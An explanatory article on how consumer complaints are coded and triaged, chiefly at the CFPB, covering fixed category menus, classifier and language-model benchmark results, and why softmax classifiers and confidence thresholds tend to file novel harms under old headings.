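# Automated complaint triage and what fixed category schemes hide from regulators

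## What happens to a complaint before a regulator sees it?

Complaint triage is the first sorting of the reports that people send to a regulator, a public body or a company. It determines whether anyone reads a report, who reads it, and how soon. Large agencies receive more reports than their staff can read, so they use a category scheme, a fixed list of headings, often in several levels, under which every report must be filed. The heading attached to a report is its code. The narrative is the free text in which the person describes what happened. Staff read narratives one at a time, while a computer can count millions of codes, so much of what an agency learns from these reports depends on the codes. Increasingly, software also assigns the codes.

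Consumer complaints, grievance mechanisms and safety reports all work roughly like this, but they have different purposes. A consumer complaint is about a company. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces federal consumer finance law, defines it in its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) as a submission that expresses dissatisfaction with an identifiable entity, or suspicion of wrongdoing by it, and that comes from the consumer's own experience with a financial product. The complainant usually wants something put right. A grievance mechanism is a channel for people affected by a public body or a project to seek redress from it, such as a family whose land a new road will cross or a resident whose street has had no water for a week. A safety report is a notice to a regulator or a manufacturer that a car, a medicine or a medical device has hurt someone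 or nearly did. The filer, often a doctor or the manufacturer, may get nothing in return, because the purpose is to find the hazard before it hurts other people.

In practice the purposes overlap. Adam Rust, director of financial services at the Consumer Federation of America, called the CFPB's complaint system a "critical early warning system" for state attorneys general and other state regulators in a statement from the federation (2026). But a complaint can be resolved without serving as a warning, if the complainant gets her money back and nobody notices what went wrong.

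### The path of one complaint

The CFPB has taken complaints since 2011, and its documents describe a complaint's route in enough detail to trace an example. Suppose someone phones Dana's bank with a computer-generated copy of her voice, passes the bank's voice check and has $3,000 sent out of her checking account. The bank refuses a refund because the voice matched.

Dana files online, as 98% of complainants did in 2024, according to the supporting statement for the CFPB's *Consumer Response Intake Form*. She first chooses from menus, which the CFPB's *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023) lists in full. There are 11 products. Each has issues, nearly always grouped under sub-products, and many issues have sub-issues. Dana picks "Checking or savings account" and then "Checking account". Several issues could fit. "Managing an account" has a sub-issue for deposits and withdrawals,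 and "Problem with a lender or other company charging your account" has one called "Transaction was not authorized". If she had started from the money transfer product, she would have found "Fraud or scam".

All of these partly fit, but none mentions a copied voice. She has to choose the issue that best describes the problem, so she picks "Managing an account" and "Deposits and withdrawals". Information is first lost at this step, because the code records where the money was but not how it left. Another customer with the same story could reasonably have filed it under a different product.

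Some branches of the menu end in a residual category for complaints that fit nowhere else. A credit card holder can choose "Other problem", but Dana has no such option for her checking account, so she must use a heading written for something else. Residual categories can grow very large. In 2025, the two most common types of debt in complaints about debt collectors were "I do not know" and "Other debt". The CFPB reports that they ran 240% and 111% above their monthly averages for the previous two years. An analyst who sees only those numbers can't tell which problems grew. CFPB staff read the complaint narratives and found that many people were complaining about unfamiliar debts that had appeared on their credit reports.

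After filling in the menus, Dana writes a narrative of what happened and what she wants the bank to do about it, and she can attach documents. From then on, the narrative is the complaint's only record of the copied voice.

Dana chose her own code, but consumers don't always choose theirs. If she had telephoned or written, a "Consumer Guide", a contractor at the agency's call center, would have typed the complaint into the system. The CFPB's *Consumer Response System v.2* (2024), a privacy assessment of the database, acknowledges the risk that the person taking a call will record the complaint inaccurately, and lists training and a read-through with the caller as safeguards. Those safeguards catch a wrong name or date, but they are less likely to catch the omission of a detail that the contractor judged unimportant and the caller did not think to insist on. In other complaint systems, a program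 reads the narrative and assigns the code.

According to the CFPB's *Your company's role in the complaint process*, the agency then screens the complaint for completeness and sends it to the company's online portal. Many complaints go to a company or another agency automatically, and some need manual review. In 2025, 97% of the complaints the CFPB sent to companies went out within a day. For many complaints, then, the first person to read the narrative probably works for the company the complaint is about.

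The CFPB sent 82% of the 2025 checking and savings complaints to companies, referred 15% to other regulators and found 3% "not actionable". If Dana's bank has $10 billion or less in assets, the CFPB passes her complaint to a different regulator, and the complaint never appears in the CFPB's public database.

If Dana's bank is a large one, it has 15 calendar days to respond, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It then attaches a second code, which describes its own response. It can choose "Closed with monetary relief", "Closed with non-monetary relief" or "Closed with explanation", which means the customer got only a written answer. In 2025, banks closed 83% of checking and savings complaints with an explanation and 10% with monetary relief. The CFPB notes that when banks turn down a fraud claim, they often argue that the customer authorized the payment, because whoever made it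 had the right PIN or text confirmation. Dana's bank would presumably make the same argument about her voice. Her complaint closes on time, and the response code doesn't show that the bank's identity check failed.

A company can also choose an administrative response such as "Alerted CFPB," which covers suspected fraud by the complainant, unauthorized third parties, lawsuits, and scams or business identity theft. Complaints closed that way do not appear in the public database. Complaints that a company returns as duplicates are also left out of the totals. Companies returned about 302,200 of these in 2025. Many were surely real duplicates, but the company that is the subject of the complaint decides what counts as one.

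The CFPB checks companies' responses by sampling. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Effectively Monitors Consumer Complaints but Can Enhance Certain Processes* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, explains that staff would review about 370 complaints for a company that had 10,000. They ask whether the response was timely and complete, and whether the company picked the right response code. The audit found that the office generally followed its procedures, with a staff that had shrunk from 167 in 2018 to 125 in 2023. But these reviews test the company's answer, not whether "Managing an account" was a good description of what happened to Dana. An earlier Federal Reserve OIG audit (2015) recommended separate checks on the accuracy of the fields in the public database.

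Dana's complaint then becomes a row in that database, with a date, a product, an issue, a company and a response code. It has no narrative, because the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing narratives (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations*, 2026). In the annual report, the complaint is counted among 104,200 about checking and savings accounts. The most common issue among them was "Managing an account", which ran 52% above its monthly average for the previous two years.

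An analyst would examine that rise for a signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a hazard worth investigating. The rise may not be one. The CFPB notes that checking and savings complaints jumped in early 2025, after it had announced several enforcement cases, and such publicity brings in complaints about old problems as easily as new ones. Conversely, if 200 people had told Dana's story that year, they would have made up about 0.2% of the checking and savings complaints, far too few to visibly change the trend.

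CFPB staff and partner agencies can still read the narratives at this point. They can use a tool called Complaint Explorer to search complaints and plot trends by product, issue, company or place. The annual report draws on such reading. It notes, for example, that most complaints about fraudulent withdrawals involve electronic transfers made by a scammer or at a scammer's prompting, which no heading on the checking account menu would have revealed. The report's description covers only complaints in which the company confirmed a relationship with the customer and replied with an explanation or relief. Staff also can't find complaints about copied voices through a search unless someone thinks to search for them.

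### Why the headings are fixed

Although the codes leave out a lot, the CFPB argues in its statement on the intake form that consumers have to provide information in a consistent form so that the agency and the companies can process so many complaints and meet their obligations. For example, a program can route Dana's complaint to the right portal within a day because she picked the product and the company from lists. If it had only her narrative, a person or program would first have to work out which firm she meant and which regulator is responsible for it.

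There is also a legal reason. Congress requires timely responses to consumers, which the CFPB has turned into the 15-day and 60-day limits. Congress also requires a yearly report on the numbers, types and resolution of complaints, which the agency cannot produce without a list of complaint types.

An agency also has good reason to leave its scheme alone because it can compare complaints across years only if the headings keep the same meaning. In August 2023, the CFPB replaced its April 2017 list with new menus. These added an issue for debt collectors who pester people by text message, email or social media, all of which were well established before 2023. They also added headings for rental debt and for earned wage access, a kind of advance on pay. When the menus change, old complaints keep their original codes to preserve the integrity of the data, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Complaint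 Database*. This is sensible, but it means the count under a new heading starts from zero, however long people have been complaining about the problem.

A scheme can serve all of these purposes even if its headings describe the harm poorly, or if it has no heading for what happened to Dana. Routing requires the right company and product, the annual report requires a list, and comparison requires that the list stay the same.

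### Volume and the June 2026 changes

The CFPB counted about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. News reports such as *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) round the last two figures to 3.2 and 6.6 million. One person can account for several complaints, because someone with a problem on a credit report can complain about up to four companies in one submission. The counts exclude some submissions, including duplicates and tips from whistleblowers.

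Credit and consumer reporting accounted for about 5.8 million complaints in 2025, or 88% of the total, up from 44% in 2019. The CFPB correctly attributes almost all of the recent growth in the total to this one product. Complaints about all other products also quadrupled, from roughly 198,000 in 2019 to about 829,000 in 2025, but that increase is barely visible in a chart of the total.

The CFPB attributes much of the high complaint volume to misuse: credit repair firms that file complaints as a business, influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI tools that write or submit complaints for people. It announced changes to the portal on June 24, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). People who open an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number, and third parties must disclose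 their role. A new manual tells companies how to use the response codes, because the CFPB found that some had been using different definitions of "Closed with non-monetary relief", which complicates comparisons of companies by response code. The agency also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days.

The most contested change is a notice that tells people with an error on their credit report to dispute it with the credit reporting company before they come to the CFPB. An early form appeared in February, when, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026), users had to click through three additional pages before filing. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* adds that they had to attest to a prior dispute before they could reach the form. The CFPB argues that the Fair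 Credit Reporting Act sets up a dispute process and that people are using complaints to get around it. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center replied, in a statement published by Americans for Financial Reform, that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires people to go to the credit bureaus first. If a person gives up at the notice, the complaint database records neither a category code nor a narrative.

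The CFPB is also exploring new administrative responses, one for complaints without a prior dispute and another for users who appear to abuse the process. Companies' use of the existing responses is a reason for caution. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion that the complainant had committed fraud, and one nationwide credit reporting company accounted for more than 90% of those returns. Three such companies dominate the market, and this one probably used the response more freely than the other two, rather than attracting nearly all the fraud. The CFPB itself says that companies have applied the administrative responses differently.

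## How does software sort complaints, and how accurate is it?

Software that sorts complaints assigns each narrative a heading from the category scheme. Developers have built it in three main ways: a linear classifier that uses word counts, a fine-tuned language model, and a large language model with the category list in its prompt. They process this shortened version of Dana's complaint quite differently: "Someone copied my voice, called my bank and took $3,000 from my checking account."

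### One complaint, three methods

A word-count program gives each word in a complaint a value, usually with a formula called TF-IDF. The value is higher the more often the word occurs in that complaint and the fewer other complaints contain it. A linear classifier, typically logistic regression, has a weight for each word in each category. It multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds up the products for each category and picks the category with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights so that, across thousands of past complaints, the category the complainant chose tends to get the highest total.

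Dana's words might add up to 2.1 for "Managing an account" and 0.4 for "Fraud or scam" (these numbers are invented). Most of the 2.1 would come from "checking" and "account". If those were the only two categories, the standard conversion into probabilities would give "Managing an account" 85%. The word "voice" has a high value because it is rare, but its weight is probably close to zero, since the past complaints that contain it may be about voicemails from debt collectors. Word order has no effect, so "Someone called my bank" and "my bank called someone" produce the same counts.

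A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained first on a large amount of general text and then on labeled complaints. The example in *ECBS5200 Week 1*, the slides of a spring 2026 course at Central European University in Vienna, is ModernBERT-base, which has 149 million parameters. It splits a complaint into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 22 layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent a token based on the surrounding tokens. The word "took" therefore gets different numbers in "took $3,000 from my account" and "took three weeks to reply". The network represents the whole complaint as 768 numbers, and a new final layer turns these into one score per category. The training penalty for each complaint is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right category. The penalty is 0.16 if p is 85% and 3.91 if p is 2%.

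The course's model uses only the first 128 tokens of each complaint, which is enough for 85–90% of complaints. According to the slides, the type of complaint is usually clear from the first few sentences, which is probably true. But if Dana wrote a long complaint and didn't mention the copied voice until the third paragraph, the model would categorize her complaint without that fact.

A large language model can sort complaints without any labeled examples. The user puts the category list and the complaint in the prompt and asks for the best match. The prompt in *Think Before You Classify* (Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos, 2025), for example, asks for the "most appropriate" category from a predefined list, without explanations. Given Dana's complaint and a list of CFPB issues, a current model would very likely answer "Fraud or scam". That arguably describes her complaint better than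 the issue she chose, though it doesn't mention the voice either.

### Scores on 113 categories

The Vienna course ran all of these methods on the same CFPB complaints, with 57,846 for training, and treated the issue each complainant had chosen as the right answer. The raw data had 153 issue labels. Central European University's *When Your “Ready to Use” Dataset Has the Same Category Listed Twice* (2026) explains that some were duplicates because the CFPB reworded its form in April 2017 and old complaints kept their old labels. "Incorrect information on credit report" and "Incorrect information on your report" each had more than 7,000 complaints. Merging such pairs left 120 categories. The instructors then dropped the seven categories with fewer than five complaints each, which removed only 16 complaints. This is sensible in a course on training classifiers, since a program can't learn a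 category from one example, but for a regulator, a category with three complaints could be a leftover from an old form or the start of a new kind of complaint.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Categories it never got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common category | 23.0% | 0.003 | 112 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 54.2% | 0.132 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT (149 million parameters) | 56.6% | 0.209 | 46 |
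| Fine-tuned small generative model (494 million) | 57.0% | 0.240 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the category list | 44.0% | 0.174 | not given |

Accuracy is the share of complaints for which the program's category matches the label. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all 113 categories, so a category with few complaints counts as much as one with many. A category's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of complaints the program put in the category that belong there, and recall R is the share of complaints belonging in the category that the program put there.

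Accuracy and average F1 can differ widely, as the first row of the table shows. A program that always answers "Incorrect information on your report" is right 23% of the time. Its precision for that category is 0.23 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.37. Its F1 for each of the other 112 categories is zero, so the average over all 113 is 0.003.

The word-count program more than doubles that accuracy, but it never predicts 70 of the 113 categories. It learns by reducing a total penalty for errors, and getting a small category right barely lowers that total. The largest category, with 14,815 training complaints, accounts for about a quarter of the penalty, while a category with eight complaints accounts for about 0.01%. Fine-tuned models do better on rare categories, but the best one in the table still fails completely on about a third of them.

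The language model given only the list of headings has the lowest accuracy of the real methods, but it beats the word-count method on macro-F1, probably because it can use a rare heading without past examples. Central European University's *44% Accuracy Without a Single Training Example* (2026) describes where it went wrong. Opus got 100% of the "Fraud or scam" complaints right and none of those labeled "Deposits and withdrawals". Some headings are self-explanatory, but others depend on conventions that their names don't convey. At the CFPB, "Incorrect information on your report" means that the data are wrong, while "Improper use of your report" means that somebody looked at the report without permission. A short guide to such distinctions raised accuracy from 36% to 44%, while switching to a model that cost 20 times as much didn't raise it at all.

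Anthropic's stronger models released since Opus 4.6 may well score higher, but even they can't deduce an undocumented filing convention from a heading. Somebody has to supply the convention through examples or explanations. *Beyond Zero-Shot* tests one way to do this, which is to find past complaints similar to the new one and include them in the prompt with their labels. The literature review in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) says this method works better than giving the model the list of categories alone. In the Vienna tests, adding more than two examples per category made results worse, so the choice of examples probably matters.

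### Higher scores on five categories

Other studies report much better results, mainly because they set an easier task. Roumeliotis and colleagues used a public collection of about 162,400 CFPB complaints from 2020 and 2021. Its creator had merged nine products into five broad categories, so car loans, student loans, payday loans and mortgages all became "mortgages and loans". The researchers removed every complaint longer than 500 characters, although the average length was 588, and drew 200 complaints from each category. They tested 14 language models, with only the list of categories in the prompt. The best, OpenAI's o1, got 77.7% right, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, got 69.1%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are a better guide to the difficulty of the task than to what software can do now.

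In that study, GPT-4o labeled three complaints "auto loan" and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite labeled one "student loans", though neither category was on the list. The researchers counted these labels as errors and suspected a bias from training. They are errors for a program that feeds a database, but they describe the complaints more exactly than "mortgages and loans", and they were wrong because the study had merged narrower categories.

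Gopinathan and Manzoor (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Class Analysis of Consumer Complaints Using Frozen MiniLM Embeddings*, used what appears to be the same collection, with 162,421 complaints in five categories. They trained on 80% of it and tested on the rest. A network that combined language-model representations with a few keywords and a sentiment score reached 86.5% accuracy, only about one percentage point more than logistic regression on plain word counts (85.5%). A program that always answered "credit reporting" would have scored 56%, because that category made up 56% of the collection.

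The paper reports the same value, 0.8653, for recall and accuracy, which suggests that its recall figure is an average over categories weighted by size. Such an average always equals accuracy, because each category's recall is the share of its complaints sorted correctly, and weighting those shares by category size gives the share of all complaints sorted correctly. The recall figure therefore adds no information about small categories beyond what accuracy gives, and it can't support the paper's suggestion that the model is unlikely to favor particular classes.

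### Whose answer counts as right?

All of these scores measure agreement with a label, and for the issue and product headings the label is usually whatever the complainant picked from a menu. Several headings partly fitted Dana's complaint. Suppose that of 100 people with her exact story, 60 choose "Managing an account" and 40 choose "Fraud or scam". A program does best by answering "Managing an account" every time, which scores 60%. Better software can't raise that score, because the narratives don't contain the reason people chose differently.

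This may explain why larger models gained so little in Vienna, where accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.7% when the instructors replaced the 494-million-parameter model with one about six times its size. It may also partly explain the score of zero for "Deposits and withdrawals". The current menus list that as a sub-issue under "Managing an account", but in the course's data it is a separate category, probably left over from the older form. A program that filed such a complaint under "Managing an account" would have been marked wrong even though its answer was correct under today's menu.

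A better standard would be the judgment of several trained people who each code the same narratives without seeing the complainant's choice. How often they agreed would also show how much accuracy is possible. None of the benchmarks above includes this kind of coding, so a score of 57% could mean that the program is wrong nearly half the time or that complainants choose categories inconsistently.

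Some researchers predict a complaint's outcome instead of its category. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of diverse evaluation metrics in NLP-based assessment and text generation*, trained programs to distinguish complaints that won relief from those that got only an explanation. They kept only products, issues and companies with more than 1,000 complaints, which removed the rarer ones before testing. Wang and colleagues used 176,942 complaints about bank accounts to predict monetary relief, training their program on older complaints and testing it on newer ones. The program scored a randomly chosen complaint that won money above a randomly chosen one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 69% for a method based on word counts.

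Outcome labels also have problems. The CFPB found that when companies chose the wrong response code, they most often chose "Closed with explanation" for customers who had received relief. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the company's identity predicted the response far better than the issue or sub-issue did. Bank of America typically paid in 30–50% of complaints, while Capital One paid in under 15%, and in later years under 5%. An agency that used predictions of company responses to decide what to read first would get to Dana's complaint later if her bank seldom pays.

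### What accuracy conceals

Suppose an agency receives a million complaints and 100 of them concern a novel harm. Misfiling all 100 would lower a program's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which would take Gopinathan and Manzoor's 86.53% to 86.52%. Anyone comparing two programs would rightly ignore that difference, since chance alone produces much larger ones.

At the CFPB's 2025 volume, 1 in 10,000 complaints is about 660. The bureau's smallest product category, deposit advances, isn't much larger, with 899 of 6,635,408 complaints. A program that never used that category would lose 0.014 percentage points of accuracy. Labeling every complaint "credit or consumer reporting" would be right 87.5% of the time.

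Macro-F1 fixes this for deposit advances, because a category with 899 complaints counts as much as one with 5.8 million. It doesn't fix it for a novel harm. A harm without a heading has no F1, so it is missing from the average. In fact the true cost in a benchmark may be less than 0.01 points. The 100 complainants all had to choose some existing heading, and the test treats their choices as correct. If Dana files under "Managing an account" and the program does the same, the benchmark records a success. (Why programs of this kind have no way to answer "none of these" is a matter for the next section.)

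Checking a random sample by hand helps little when complaints are this rare. A sample of 1,000 complaints, the size that Roumeliotis and colleagues used, has about a 10% chance of containing any of the 100. For a 95% chance, staff would need to read about 30,000 complaints.

Accuracy is still a reasonable measure of routing. If the purpose is to get mortgage complaints to the mortgage team, a program that does so 95% of the time is better than one that does so 85% of the time, and rare complaints don't matter much. But high accuracy isn't evidence that the agency will notice something new.

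### Does wording change the result?

Two people can also report the same facts in different words. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how much the wording affects a model's decision about what a complainant should get. Priest told two language models to rewrite each of 1,000 CFPB complaints in 36 styles and keep every fact. The styles combined the writer's age, education, social class and home (urban, suburban or rural). Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two were small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option.

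Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-class style did slightly better, but no group's rate of monetary awards differed from its counterpart's by more than half a percentage point. Answers on individual complaints varied more. Two versions of the same complaint got different answers on whether to award money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6–3.3% with Jev. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases. If it had chosen those cases at random, two versions would have differed about 16% of the time, rather than 3.8%. For roughly one complaint in seven, though, its 36 answers on money were not all the same.

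Some of the rewrites changed facts. Two other models audited them and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7%. When Priest excluded the flagged rewrites from a sample of complaints, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate was still 94% of its former level, so altered facts explain little of the instability. Having a model rewrite every complaint in a plain, uniform style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more consistent.

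The facts in a complaint affected the outcome much more than its writing style did. For 200 of the complaints, Priest had a model write two altered versions, one that added a documented bank error and one that recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as terms the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary awards differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions. Across the three systems, such edits had 49 to 387 times the effect of the largest gap between writing styles. This is reassuring for familiar facts, such as a bank error with a dollar loss, but the experiment did not include unfamiliar ones, such as a copied voice.

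Priest tested how wording affects remedies, but not how it affects category codes. Wording probably affects codes too, especially when two categories fit a complaint roughly equally well, but it is unclear how often this happens.

### Who uses such software?

There is much less evidence that public bodies sort complaints this way than there is research on how to do it. The CFPB is a poor example, even though most of these studies use its data. Complainants choose their own product and issue, so the agency has little need for a program to do it, and their choices give researchers a large, free set of labeled texts. According to the CFPB's 2024 privacy assessment, the agency's complaint system is case-management software on Salesforce, a commercial platform.

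Chilbert (2025), the CFPB's chief information officer and acting chief AI officer, describes the agency's use of AI as "limited in scope and scale" in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*. The plan lists automated document classification as an aim and gives priority to low-risk administrative uses, but it does not mention complaints. It also promises a public inventory of AI uses, where a complaint classifier would naturally be listed.

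In an earlier letter, NAFCU, a trade association of credit unions, quoted a CFPB report as stating that the agency was using AI to help prioritize which firms and products to examine. NAFCU objected that the CFPB had never disclosed where it applied machine learning, and named the complaint database as one possibility. This was a guess by an interested party, but if it was right, software could affect which complaints lead to an examination without ever assigning a category.

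*Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) notes that other US bank regulators have announced that they use AI to analyze large amounts of unstructured text. The announcements don't establish that the regulators use it to choose which complaints get read. For their research, Jou and colleagues used language models to score CFPB narratives for qualities that the menus don't record, such as how easily the bank could have fixed the problem. Although this wasn't triage, it shows that software can add information to a complaint as well as reduce it to a heading.

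India's National Consumer Helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in the 2023–24 financial year, and trained staff handled them, according to *Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a chatbot that explains consumer law and helps people draft a complaint before it reaches the helpline, but does not sort the complaints that arrive there.

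## Why does a new kind of harm end up in an old category?

A new kind of harm usually resembles an old one in some respects. Dana lost money from a checking account through a transfer she did not authorize. The CFPB's menus have headings for checking accounts and unauthorized transfers, and only the copied voice is new. The people who file such complaints and the programs that sort them therefore tend to use an old heading. The count under that heading then rises too little for anyone to notice, and the misfiled complaints can become training data for the next program.

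### People choose a heading before they tell the story

A list such as the CFPB's menu, which complainants work through before they write a narrative, can change what people report. Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organization, describes an experiment in which it asked voters after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most to them. Some heard a list of five issues, and others answered in their own words. An issue outside the five was named by 43% of those who heard no list but only 8% of those who heard it, although they were free to name others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the list led about four in five people who would have named an unlisted issue to choose a listed one. Opinions are probably easier to sway than the memory of losing $3,000. But Pew's respondents could name another issue, and Dana's menu doesn't allow that.

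Some people have no word for what happened to them. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) called one form of this problem hermeneutical injustice. In her later definition, people suffer it when they can't understand an important social experience or make others understand it, and a significant cause is that some group has been excluded from the ways a society interprets experience.

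*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells the story of Carmita Wood, Fricker's main example. Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her. She quit in 1974 and applied for unemployment benefits, and an official asked why she had left. In Susan Brownmiller's account, quoted by the University of Canberra's BroadAgenda, "the blank on the form needed to be filled in". Wood answered that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she told her story to a group of women who had all experienced something similar, and they came up with the name "sexual harassment".

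Wood's answer, "Personal", was valid, but the official learned nothing from it. In *Residual Categories*, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star (2010) describes a residual category as the act of discarding information that someone considers irrelevant, useless or outside the system's scope, and Wood's answer had that effect. Anyone counting people's reasons for quitting would have grouped her with those who left to move house or look after a parent.

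Clanchy notes that several philosophers doubt Fricker's claim that Wood failed to understand her own experience, since Wood chose to seek help from a feminist group. Her failure to convey it to the official is less controversial. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) examines cases in which a marginalized group has its own terms for an experience but the wider society does not share them.

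If a complainant has a word for the harm, or can simply describe the events, her narrative contains it even if her code does not. If she can write only "personal reasons", an agency could read every narrative and still miss the harm. Dana can describe the events, and her difficulty isn't an injustice in Fricker's sense, because it comes from the newness of the fraud and not from any group's exclusion. But one of Fricker's remedies would help in both situations: listeners should be alert to the possibility that a speaker lacks the right words. A call-center worker who suspects this can ask another question, while a complainant choosing from a menu gets no follow-up.

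### The program has only old answers

Most of the programs described so far are closed-set classifiers: they must choose among the categories they were trained on and can't answer "none of these". The usual reason is the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, called softmax. If there are K categories with scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of category k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)]

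Suppose a program gives Dana's complaint these invented scores:

| Heading | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an account | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
| Fraud or scam | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Transaction was not authorized | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |

Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, 11.21, so the probabilities always add up to 100% and the old categories share all of it. Suppose the complaint fits all three headings far worse, and every score is 10 points lower: −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, so the probabilities are still 66%, 24% and 10%. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) explains that softmax measures which known category fits best. It doesn't measure whether any of them fits well. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) made a similar point about an image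 classifier, that dividing by the sum keeps the probability from falling as inputs become less like the training data.

Some classifiers avoid this constraint. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026), who both work at eBay, tested classifiers on messages between the site's buyers and sellers. One type gives each of up to 112 topics its own yes-or-no probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so the classifier can assign no topic at all. But a message about something new still gets an old topic if it resembles that topic enough, as Dana's complaint would.

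### Confidence thresholds catch some new complaints

A developer can also set the program to reject uncertain inputs. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes the usual rule, which accepts the category with the highest probability if that probability reaches a threshold and otherwise marks the input as unknown. With a threshold of 80%, Dana's complaint would go to a person, because its highest probability is 66%.

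Open-set recognition is the study of this problem. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally. In the closed-set version, every test input belongs to one of a known set of categories, C. In the open-set version, some inputs come from unseen categories, and the program must return both probabilities over C and a score for whether the input belongs to C at all.

The threshold rule uses the highest probability as its score. It assumes, as *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) explains, that the probability for an unfamiliar input will be spread over many categories, leaving none with a large share. That is plausible for a complaint that resembles several categories about equally, but not for one that strongly resembles a single category and differs from it in one important fact. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that thresholds helped somewhat with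 images but still let through some that were made to fool the network. The threshold is also hard to choose, as *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out, because developers only have examples from known categories.

Chen and colleagues measured how often thresholds fail when unfamiliar categories are close to familiar ones. They trained a classifier on 100 kinds of birds and tested it on photographs of those kinds and 100 others. The threshold was strict enough to reject 24% of the familiar birds, yet the classifier still accepted 16% of the unfamiliar ones as familiar. It accepted 44% of the unfamiliar birds to which it gave a confidence of at least 90%. These figures imply that more than a third of the unfamiliar birds received a confidence that high.

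In a similar test with aircraft, a stronger image network didn't remove the problem. It raised the share of familiar aircraft that the program identified and accepted from 10% to 50%, but the share of high-confidence unfamiliar aircraft that the program accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%.

Vaze and colleagues were more optimistic. Across standard image benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known categories and its ability to tell known from unknown. Both results can be true, because Vaze and colleagues averaged over all unknown images, including easy ones, while Chen and colleagues looked only at those the classifier was most confident about. Better classifiers probably catch more unfamiliar inputs overall. But confident mistakes matter most for triage, because an agency that sends its staff the complaints the classifier is unsure about will file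 the rest automatically.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) passes a message to a language model only if the first classifier is uncertain, so a new kind of complaint that the classifier confidently puts in an old category never gets a second look. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether each message is familiar before sorting it. A new kind of complaint that closely resembles a known category could presumably still pass the check.

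### Language models with a "none of these" option

A developer can offer a large language model the option "none of these", because the model writes its answer as text. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, offered this option to three models that sorted lines of dialogue from TV shows by the speaker's intention. The F1 score for recognizing lines that fitted no category was 0.12 for Llama 3, 0.35 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.39 for Mixtral. People scored only 0.63 on the same collection, so the boundary was unclear to them too.

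Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models on a task where it was clear whether any option was valid. They deleted the right answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining. GPT-5 still picked one of the remaining options 12% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 21% of the time. Ignorance of the mathematics explains little of this, because the rates were still 10% and 19% on questions that each model had consistently answered correctly before the deletion.

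Instructions had a much larger effect than penalties. When the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on 31% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 9% when the prompt mentioned both. Doubling the penalty made almost no difference. Stronger models now exist and may do better. But it is probably harder for a model to reject a whole list of complaint categories than a list of wrong answers in mathematics, because a category can be partly correct, as "Deposits and withdrawals" is for what happened to Dana.

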